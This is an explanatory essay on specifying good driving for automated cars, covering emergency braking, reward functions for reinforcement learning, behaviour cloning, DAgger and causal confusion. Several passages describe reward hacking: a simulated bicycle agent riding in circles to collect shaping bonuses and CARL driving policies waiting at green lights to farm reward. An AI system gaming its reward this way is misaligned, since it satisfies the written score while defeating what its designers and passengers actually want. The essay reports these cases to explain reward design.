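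Written rules have one clear advantage over examples here, because emergencies are rare in ordinary recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) describes a search through recorded German motorway traffic for situations that matched the regulation's original limits. The search found 38 cases in which the car ahead braked, rarely at more than 2.5 m/s² and never at more than 3.3 m/s², while the regulation's tests use 6 m/s². A system trained only on those cases would have no example of the car ahead braking as hard as it does in the tests.

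The rules also need checking against experience. OICA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal the international carmakers' association submitted in April, would require manufacturers to monitor safety incidents and report the critical ones to the authorities.

### Anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency braking

Engineers automated one part of emergency braking decades ago with written rules. A tyre grips best when its surface moves slightly slower than the road beneath it, a difference known as slip:

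slip = (car speed − wheel speed) / car speed

If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the surface of a braked wheel is moving at 17, the slip is 15%. On dry asphalt, grip is strongest at roughly 10% to 20% slip. If the driver brakes harder than the tyres' grip allows, the wheels lock, the slip rises to 100% and she can no longer steer.

Anti-lock brakes prevent this by measuring the speed of each wheel. When a wheel slows too abruptly, the controller releases some brake pressure, then reapplies it when the wheel picks up speed. It repeats this many times a second. Driving instructors used to teach people to pump the pedal for the same purpose, but a foot is much slower and can't brake each wheel separately.

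Anti-lock braking, like cruise control, is easy to specify because sensors can measure what matters. But the rule depends on the surface. On gravel or loose snow, a locked wheel pushes up a wedge that helps to stop the car. Anti-lock brakes can therefore lengthen the stop there, although they still let the driver steer.

With anti-lock brakes, the driver still decides whether to brake. Automatic emergency braking takes over that decision when a collision is close, and its designers must choose how close. The worked example of an ordinary stop shows why a single threshold for tau would be a poor choice. Suppose the bumper of a stationary car is 2 metres beyond the line. Near the end of her stop, the driver is moving at about 3 metres per second and would reach the bumper in 1.3 seconds if she stopped braking. A system that braked fully whenever tau fell below 1.5 seconds would interrupt her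 at almost every queue.

If the limit were lowered to 1 second, her ordinary stop would no longer trigger it. But at 15 metres per second, a car 1 second away is only 15 metres away, and stopping in that distance takes 7.5 m/s², which is more than a slippery road allows. The deceleration needed to avoid a collision distinguishes the two cases better, because it stays below 2.5 m/s² throughout her ordinary stop and reaches 7.5 m/s² in the emergency.

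That calculation still leaves out what the driver is about to do. If she is going to steer round the obstacle, she may safely get close to it. The sensors may also be wrong, for example if the radar picks up a metal plate in the road and the system treats it as a car. Designers can reduce such false activations by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but it then brakes later in real emergencies. Bontje and colleagues' boundary involves the same trade-off, since a driver who needs less evidence responds sooner and makes more mistakes.

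Even with these limits, automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. But it sometimes brakes unnecessarily. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Honda cars after hundreds of owners complained of sudden braking with nothing in the way. The stopping calculations are rarely at fault in such cases, and it is harder to establish what is ahead and whether the driver has already dealt with it.

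A system that drives the whole time can avoid many emergencies by braking earlier. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of the open-source driving software Autoware in 108 cut-ins, none of which ended in a collision. In 98 of them, Autoware was braking from the moment the test began. The deceleration needed to avoid a collision varied from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s², but Autoware's average deceleration was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², so it braked much harder than necessary in the mildest cut-ins.

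Human drivers brake harder when the danger is greater. Autoware started braking so early that moderate braking was probably enough in the urgent cases, but it braked about as hard when almost no braking was needed. The testers rated the margin it kept "Ultra-Conservative" in 91% of the runs. Passengers would be safe in such a car, but they would feel it brake for cars that posed hardly any threat, and the driver behind would have to slow down too.

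## Writing good driving as a reward function

Whether Autoware's cautious braking counts as good driving depends on how much passengers' comfort matters compared with a wide safety margin. An engineer who trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning has to put a number on that comparison, and on many others like it, before training starts.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what the score for a drive might have to include: progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car.

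A learning system needs the qualities of good driving combined into a single number, because it improves a policy by working out which of two versions is better. Suppose a designer takes off one point for each minute of travel and three for each hard stop. A 20-minute trip with no hard stops scores −20, and an 18-minute trip with one hard stop scores −21, so training favours the slower trip. If the designer halves the penalty for hard stops, the faster trip scores −19.5 and training favours it instead. Some methods let engineers choose the penalty weights after training, but someone still has to choose them before the car takes passengers.

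### Attributes that are hard to measure

Several of these attributes are hard to measure. The obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route that the car has covered, gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops people off halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

A driver who breaks the law can be fined, spend hours in court or go to prison, and there is no obvious way to measure these penalties on a single scale. Passengers' experience is even harder to define. A driver who brakes later than her passenger expects may frighten him even if the car was never in danger, and his fright won't appear in collision records. A survey after each trip would be a nuisance, and people report their own feelings unreliably, so Knox and colleagues wonder whether checking if passengers use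 the service again would be better.

Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, which would remove the need for separate weights. They offer this as a direction for research and do not work out a complete formula. Governments already put a monetary value on the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would add $11.60 to the cost of a trip.

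In practice, designers have often left attributes out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications whose rewards omitted comfort. Two others penalised hard braking, and that penalty can conflict with safety, as it can in the insurers' scores. The simplest safety term subtracts the same number of points for any collision, whether the car scrapes a post at walking pace or hits a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues add that this number is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards.

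### Reward shaping

Much of a drive's value depends on how it ends. A policy early in training may weave across the road and never reach the destination, so a reward that comes only on arrival would give it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour they expect to help, a practice known as reward shaping.

Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used reward shaping. Some designers gave points for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles. Others took points off for straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel at all, and one penalised having the turn signal on.

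These are mostly reasonable habits, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues found that their car did not take the best path round the track, partly because it earned more reward by staying in the middle. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

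Shaping can also produce reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the written reward in a way its designer did not want. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, giving it a bonus for getting closer but no penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and calculates the bonus from the change:

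bonus = γ × (potential of the next situation) − (potential of the current situation)

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 1. Riding 100 metres closer then earns 100 points and riding 100 metres back loses them, so riding in a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the papers that used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee or identified which part of the reward was the real objective.

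### How many crashes a reward function allows

Scoring a whole drive is difficult, but people can often say which of two drives is better. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it set off and crash halfway. Knox and colleagues could estimate the scores for both outcomes under nine reward functions, and seven of these scored the crash higher. The table shows their estimates for four of the nine.

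| Task | Car stays parked | Car crashes halfway | Car arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking (2019) | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| City driving at a target speed (2020) | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The first reward came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane, but only 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. A car that travels 500 metres and then crashes as badly as possible therefore scores about 500 points more than one that never moves.

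These totals depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. They also leave out the discount factor γ, which nearly all the original researchers set below 1 in training, so they reflect the written objective, not exactly the one used to train the policies.

The junction reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, and ten points off for a crash looks severe next to one point for getting across. To see how much risk it allows, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability of arriving, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

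value of parking = p × (value of arriving) + (1 − p) × (value of crashing)

They then convert p into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is there because the car covers half the route before it crashes.

Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for parking and −100 for crashing. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the car crashes on half its trips. At that rate, the car covers 15 km per crash, 10 km on a successful trip and 5 km on the trip that ends in the crash, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car crashes less than once every 15 km.

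If the designer wants a million kilometres between crashes, the car has to complete about 100,000 trips per crash. Those trips earn 10 million points, so the crash has to score about −10 million to cancel them out.

The junction reward breaks even at about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

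The comparison is rough because one of the nine tasks was a racing game and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which leaves out many minor bumps. But unreported bumps are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

### Why a beginner may learn to stay parked

Designers have a practical reason for setting low crash penalties. Suppose a beginner policy crashes on nine trips out of ten, and a crash scores −10 million. Each trip then averages about −9 million points, while staying parked scores 0. Even if the policy improved to one crash in a thousand trips, driving would still average about −9,900 points a trip.

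Parking correctly solves the problem as the designer wrote it, because the car cannot yet drive safely enough. But a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the policy may never improve. In a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, this caution has no benefit.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the final policy is still trained under the true penalty. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They did not test either suggestion on a driving task.

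### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a policy, watched how it drove, changed the formula and repeated this until they were satisfied.

Through trial and error, designers can put into a reward some of what they recognise but can't state. This may also explain why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular reward hacking in the papers, since the designers would have noticed it and changed the formula.

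But a designer can correct only the faults she sees. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to tune the reward, which gives it more time to find a loophole. Reward weights that work with one training procedure may also fail with another.

### CaRL and the green lights

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in Roach, a well-known driving policy trained in CARLA. Roach's reward is heavily shaped. At every moment, hand-written rules calculate the speed, position and direction the car should have, and the car earns points for matching them.

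At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the maximum reward for speed. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red, which earned reward steadily with no risk of a collision. Many of them later stopped doing this. But even after training, cars slowed down as they approached a green light, which made them more likely to meet a red one.

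Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with a much simpler one:

reward = (percentage of route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − (terminal penalty)

Each soft penalty is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the car's reward for progress. Driving 4 km/h over the speed limit halves the reward, and driving on the pavement or on the wrong side of the road cuts it to zero. For example, a car that covers 0.1% of its route in one step normally gets 0.1 points. If it is speeding by 4 km/h and has broken two of the six comfort limits, it gets 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.04 points.

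The drive ends, and the car stops earning points, after a serious fault such as a collision, running a red light, leaving the road or standing still for more than 90 seconds. A collision or running a red light also loses the car 1 point, while the other faults carry no further penalty. A whole route is worth at most 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting at lights or going round in circles.

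The researchers compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. They also varied the batch size, the number of moments of driving that training averages over before adjusting the policy. Large batches make it practical to collect data from many simulators at once.

With a batch of 256, the shaped reward scored 34 and the simple one 21, but with a batch of 1,024, the shaped reward's score fell to 2 and the simple reward's rose to 38. The shaped reward's score collapsed because the policy had converged on not driving at all on many routes, a different problem from the waiting at green lights. Staying still earned a high reward for position and direction but a low one for speed. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues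 think that larger batches smooth out the random variation that could help a policy escape from a poor solution like this.

They then trained a policy with the simple reward on 300 million samples, using a batch size of 16,384, and it scored 64. Its view also extended further around the car than that of the earlier policies. But a policy with the same view trained on only 10 million samples had scored 31, so most of the improvement came from the larger training run.

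### How far the simple reward supports learning the method

These results support Knox and colleagues' advice to state the outcome and let the system learn how to achieve it. Roach's rules were also sometimes wrong. They fixed in advance where the car should change lanes, while the new policy could choose for itself. Training also ended a drive if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane, so the car could not wait for a better place, and it often collided with a vehicle in the lane it was entering.

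However, the evidence compares only one simple reward with one shaped reward. With the better batch size for each, the simple reward leads by only 38 to 34, and the shaped reward's score varied by about 7 points between training runs. The simple reward's real advantage is that it kept working as the training grew, although the hints in the shaped reward helped with the small batch.

The simple reward also includes some instructions about how to drive, with penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, for uncomfortable movements and for being about to hit something. Jaeger and colleagues report that without the lane-centre penalty, the car ignored the lane markings. Keeping to a lane is a convention, and rewarding a policy only for progress along the route does little to teach it.

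The reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' first test. A car that crashes halfway ends with about 49 points, after losing 1 for the crash, while a parked car gets 0. If a car halfway along its route had to choose between stopping for good and taking a risk, the risk would have the higher expected reward unless a crash was more than 98% likely. The formula still discourages crashes when the car can finish the route more safely, because a car that crashes forfeits all the points it has yet to earn. On the benchmark's measure, the final policy had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. Jaeger and colleagues kept the terminal penalty small so that a beginner would not lose points by starting to drive.

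The comfort limits are loose too. If the deceleration at the end of the example stop drops to zero within one simulator step (0.1 seconds), the jerk is 25 m/s³, which is below the limit of 30. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data on comfort for CARLA's cars, and they warn that the driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

#### Simulation and perfect perception

Jaeger and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation. It received the exact positions of the road, vehicles and pedestrians, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. The test routes were in towns where the policy had trained and had the same seven types of hazard. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light.

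PDM-Lite, a planner built from hand-written rules, did better than the learned policy on this limited set of known hazards, with a driving score of 73. It had an unfair advantage, because the simulator gave it the type and setup of each upcoming hazard, and it had special rules for some of them. Nobody could write such rules for everything that happens on real roads. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4 km/h.

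Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second scenes from real traffic. A car that finished its route early could earn no more points, and policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this by reserving 60 of the 100 points for driving safely until the scene ended.

They also tried a version for nuPlan that added separate scores for progress, speed, comfort and safety, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. This version, trained on twice as much data, raised the result in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1. In early trials in CARLA, the same kind of reward did worse because policies again got stuck not driving. NuPlan starts each car at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so a policy can't avoid driving. How well a reward that adds up separate scores works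 may therefore depend on how the simulated drive begins.

### Testing and repairing rewards in 2026

CaRL's high score on nuPlan is less impressive than it looks. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner can nearly solve the standard nuPlan test by following its lane and checking for collisions. A planner could therefore score well there even if its reward left out most of how drivers respond to one another.

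Their own results show that too simple a reward can make driving uncomfortable. They trained a policy with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On nuPlan it made slightly more progress than a rule-based planner, but it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while the planner scored 95. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and keeping to the lane, made the driving a little more human. On a scale of realism where recorded human driving scores 0.80, the policy trained with the simple reward scored 0.64, and those trained with versions of the richer one scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

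Distelzweig and colleagues could make a car drive aggressively, normally or cautiously by adjusting the weights of the richer reward. The cautious car had slightly more collisions than the normal one, which they attributed to it hesitating in dense traffic and provoking dangerous encounters. Increasing the weights for caution may therefore not make a car safer.

They got much better results by keeping the simple reward and limiting when the learned policy was used. In their combined system, the rule-based planner drives unless all 15 of its proposed movements would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The learned policy makes suggestions only in those cases, and the system checks them for comfort and lane-keeping as well as safety. This raised the comfort score from 39 to 92.

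Other researchers have looked for signs of a bad reward inside the trained network. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares three policies with the same design and training data but different rewards. The more a reward dealt with navigation, the more the network attended to the planned route, and one policy attended to it twice as much as another. An engineer could use this method to check whether a policy attends to pedestrians before a collision happens, although a policy that does may still act wrongly.

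*CRAFT* (2026) uses two separate rewards. One frequently scores simulated movements for progress and infractions, and the other is applied only occasionally, to correct unsafe driving. This separation makes it easier to see which part of the reward caused a fault.

A designer could describe good driving in words and let an AI model work out the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) calls writing rewards by hand labour-intensive and error-prone, and instead uses a model that understands images and text to judge how safe a scene looks. The system turns those judgements into a shaping reward, so a designer would still need to check that this reward doesn't lead the car away from its real objective.

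Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well a language model can turn a description into a reward. They extended the comparison between a crash and a parked car to 500 simulated drives. Their measure is 1 if two reward functions rank all the drives in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

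In one task, the researchers had the language model write a reward function for controlling a group of automated cars on a motorway. They chose a reward as the true objective and gave the model a description of it like one a careful person might write. The model's formula scored 0.94 when the objective was only to maximise average speed, but 0.27 when it was to balance speed against safe distances. A far more detailed description, written by a model that had seen the true formula, didn't help, and the score was 0.17.

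Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also developed a method that uses comparisons instead of asking for a formula. A language model first proposes things to measure, such as speed and distance. The program then generates pairs of outcomes, collects judgments of which is better, and fits weights to those judgments. When a language model given the realistic description made the judgments, the method did no better on the balance of speed and distance, scoring −0.03. On a medical task, choosing insulin doses to limit health risks, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for asking for the formula directly.

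These are averages over only three runs, and no human drivers answered the questions. But the language model could turn "go fast" into a formula almost perfectly and, like Abbeel and Ng, had trouble weighing one aim against another.

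## Learning from recorded human driving

Drivers trade speed against safety on every trip without putting a number on either. An engineer who can't write that trade-off as a formula can record what drivers do and train a policy to imitate them.

Behaviour cloning needs only a measure of how far the policy's choices are from the driver's, known as the training loss. For steering, a common choice is the squared difference, averaged over every recorded moment:

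loss = average of (policy's steering angle − driver's steering angle)²

If the driver turned the wheel 4 degrees and the policy would have turned it 1 degree, that moment contributes the squared difference, 9. Training adjusts the network to lower the average over all moments. The formula has no terms for lanes, kerbs or other cars, so nobody has to state a rule for dealing with them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes an even simpler version for tasks with a fixed list of actions, in which the loss is the fraction of moments when the policy and the expert choose differently.

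### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

By about 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University was training a small neural network, ALVINN, to copy human steering. It drove a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN*, learned from simulated pictures of roads. Generating 1,200 pictures took about six hours of computing, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate generator.

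In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead of simulated pictures. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and selected one of 30 steering directions. Someone drove the van at about 6 km/h for five minutes while the network learned to predict the driver's steering. The van could then drive itself along the same road, and along stretches not used in training, at its top speed of 32 km/h.

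But a person who steers well stays in the middle of the road, so the recording never shows how to get back there. Pomerleau's program therefore made 14 extra images from each real one, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. The driver had not steered from any of these positions, so Pomerleau used a simple geometric rule that aimed the van at the point the driver had been heading for. This early system still relied on a written rule for returning to the middle of the road, though it needed none for following the road.

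### Why small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm the missing recoveries can do. Suppose a policy makes T decisions during a drive and chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations a human driver gets into. If the car always recovered at once, the expected number of wrong decisions would be Tε.

In closed loop, however, the first mistake may take the car somewhere the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the first decision then costs T points, one at the second decision costs T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives:

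expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

For a policy that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong once in 10,000, the results are:

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected wrong decisions, instant recovery | Upper limit, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 0.12 | 72 |
| 4 minutes | 2,400 | 0.24 | 288 |

Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the last column. Ross and Bagnell's bound is T²ε, about twice as high, because it allows for the mistakes being concentrated at the start of the drive, when each has the largest effect. A test on recorded driving would give the same 0.01% error rate for a car that recovers from its mistakes and one that doesn't.

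The bound describes the worst case. When a car is a few centimetres off centre, the road still looks much like it does in the recordings, and the car will often drift back to the centre, though the training loss does not guarantee this.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples from the policy's own mistakes. They called the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

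1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Recording more laps by a human player didn't help ordinary behavioral cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and after 15 rounds it never did.

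The gap in the recordings was clearer in a second game, *Super Mario Bros.* The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings had no examples of getting unstuck. The cloned player sometimes got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there. DAgger supplied the missing examples after this had happened a few times.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound. If one wrong action adds at most u penalty points when the expert takes over immediately, the whole drive adds about uTε points, where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into. With u = 5 and the same error rate as before, the two-minute drive adds about 0.6 points, compared with an upper limit of 72. This improvement requires that the car can recover from mistakes. If the first mistake puts it in a ditch, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

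DAgger also requires the driver to supply the steering for a car that isn't responding to her, which is awkward when her skill is tacit. The drivers in the lane-change experiments steered back reliably only when they could feel the car move, so a driver labelling images at a desk may give answers that she would never give on the road. It is also too dangerous to let a half-trained policy drive in real traffic to find out where it goes wrong.

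### Steering angles and game buttons

For more than a decade, many researchers expected plain cloning to do badly on long tasks because of the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues found that its performance on these tasks depends partly on the training loss. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalty is 0.7 if the policy gave that action a probability of 50%, and 6.9 if it gave 0.1%.

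With this loss, the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses one set of rules throughout, and the network can represent what the expert does. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

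Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain why these reassuring results may not apply to steering. The results require the policy to match the expert exactly most of the time. A policy can do that when the action is a button press, but a steering angle can take any value, so the policy may get ever closer to the driver's angle without ever matching it.

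They proved that these tiny differences can grow exponentially. In the tasks they constructed, the error in use is at least about 1.05^H times the error on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of decisions. That factor is about 130 for 100 decisions and about 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance fades if nobody touches the controls.

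The proof uses two hypothetical vehicles that respond differently to steering, and recordings too sparse to show which one the policy is driving. Each vehicle has an expert driver whose steering stabilises it but would destabilise the other. A policy that closely matches the recordings will destabilise at least one of the vehicles. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the recordings.

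The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and depends only on the current situation. If the system can be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth in error from such recordings alone. The tasks are constructed, so the figures don't predict how far a real car will drift. A car falls between the stable and unstable cases, because a brief steering error sends it steadily off course until someone corrects it.

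Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around her usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show how to get that spread without questioning the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does. Engineers add small random disturbances to the controls while the expert performs the task, and record her corrections. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. Pomerleau calculated how the road would look from a shifted car, whereas this method actually disturbs the car and records the driver's own corrections. For stable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend having the policy commit to several actions at a time, which gives it fewer chances to react to its own errors.

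### A cloned policy at the edge of the road

The problem Pomerleau worked around still appears in modern systems. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) started a cloned policy near the edge of a road, a position that human recordings rarely contain. The car needed to slow down and turn carefully, but the policy steered too little and the car drifted off the road. In another scene, the car ahead slowed to a stop, and the policy kept going straight and hit it.

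Rowe and colleagues trained a second policy with a form of DAgger in which a computer program, the teacher, replaced the human expert. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it the exact position of everything around it. The student policy received only pictures of a simplified world made of boxes and lines. From any situation the student got into, the teacher could demonstrate the next few seconds of driving without fatigue or danger. Copies of the student drove all the other vehicles, an arrangement known as self-play. The researchers then adapted the image-processing part of the network to real camera pictures.

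The new policy slowed down at the road edge and returned to its lane. These two scenes are illustrations, but the scores also favor the new method. On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, a policy cloned from human driving scored 20.7, and one with the same design trained by the new method scored 33.2. In a separate comparison of training methods, cloning scored 18.6, DAgger without self-play 30.1 and DAgger with self-play 33.2. Most of the improvement came from training on the student's own mistakes. Cloning also stopped improving after about 100 million steps of experience, while the new method kept improving.

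The gap was much smaller for a design that generates 64 possible paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score, with the cloned policy scoring 35.7 and the new one 38.5. The cloned policy did better than the new one in the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to escape them by driving fast. Its collisions happened at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 1.9 for the new policy.

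Recordings of human driving include debris, bad weather and unusual obstacles, which the box world lacks. Rowe and colleagues expect the best systems to train on both.

### The record doesn't show which cue mattered

A policy can also fail because it has learned the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on during almost every moment of braking, so a network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, can't use this cue.

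A network that has learned to brake when the dashboard brake light is on will brake on the road only if it is already braking. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the car keeps going. A second network that can't see the light has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. Policies with this extra input predicted recorded actions well, but they generally performed worse in use or needed many more demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to compare driving policies with and without information about the car's recent path.

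| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy that predicted human driving more accurately drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, but the difference in distance is large. Knowing where the car has just been is useful to a driver, but this extra information also let the policy score well by assuming that the driver would keep doing what she was doing. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses a related fault called the inertia problem. A cloned car that has stopped tends to stay stopped, because a car that is stationary in one recorded moment is usually stationary in the next.

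ALVINN had a similar fault. Pomerleau trained it on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. When he turned the van round, it swerved from side to side. The edges of the road were faint, so the network had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because the light and the braking will occur together in all of them. To separate the two, De Haan and colleagues propose either switching the light on or off and asking the expert what she would do, or testing policies that ignore different inputs to see which drives best. With n possible cues there are 2ⁿ combinations, or over a million for 20 cues, so they train a single network that can work with any combination, then use a small number of trials to choose one.

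### Cues that nobody recorded

Covering the dashboard works because the real cause, the pedestrian, is still visible in the image. It can't help when the cause was never recorded, as with the sound of wet tyres. If a driver on a wet bend feels the back of the car begin to slide and eases off the accelerator, a camera records only the wet bend and the driver lifting her foot for no apparent reason.

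A policy trained on that recording may ignore the movement as random variation. Or it may connect the movement with something that happened to be visible, such as a road sign, and ease off at every similar sign. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* cites earlier work showing that copying an expert's actions doesn't always lead to good results when the expert and the learner have different senses.

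A missing cue matters less when the recording contains the same information in another form. During a lane change, a driver feels a sideways push, but video shows the lane markings moving across the view, and a network may be able to use them to time the second steering movement. The start of a slide is harder to see in video.

Recording more sensor data may not help, because each additional sensor may pick up a signal that results from the driver's actions rather than prompting them. For example, a system trained on recordings that include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes could learn to brake when the light is on. The driver may be unable to say which signals to keep.

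### Can behaviour reveal the objective?

If engineers knew what the driver was trying to achieve, they could train a policy on that objective, and it could learn on its own to steer back from the edge of the road. They can try to infer the objective from her driving with inverse reinforcement learning, the method Abbeel and Ng used. This requires assuming some relationship between what people want and what they do.

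Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two obstacles. The first is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no choice is then better than another. Doubling every reward or adding Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus for progress towards a goal doesn't change which behaviour is best, so nobody can tell from watching a perfect driver whether her reward includes the bonus.

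Other differences have practical consequences. Suppose a driver always keeps to 80 km/h on a road where that is the limit. She may want to obey the law, or she may dislike the noise her car makes above that speed. Both explanations fit every recording, but they predict different speeds if the limit rises to 100.

Skalse and Abate point out that this ambiguity isn't always a problem. An engineer who only wants a policy that drives like the recordings can use any reward that produces one. The ambiguity matters when the policy has to act in a new situation, or when someone wants to know what the driver values.

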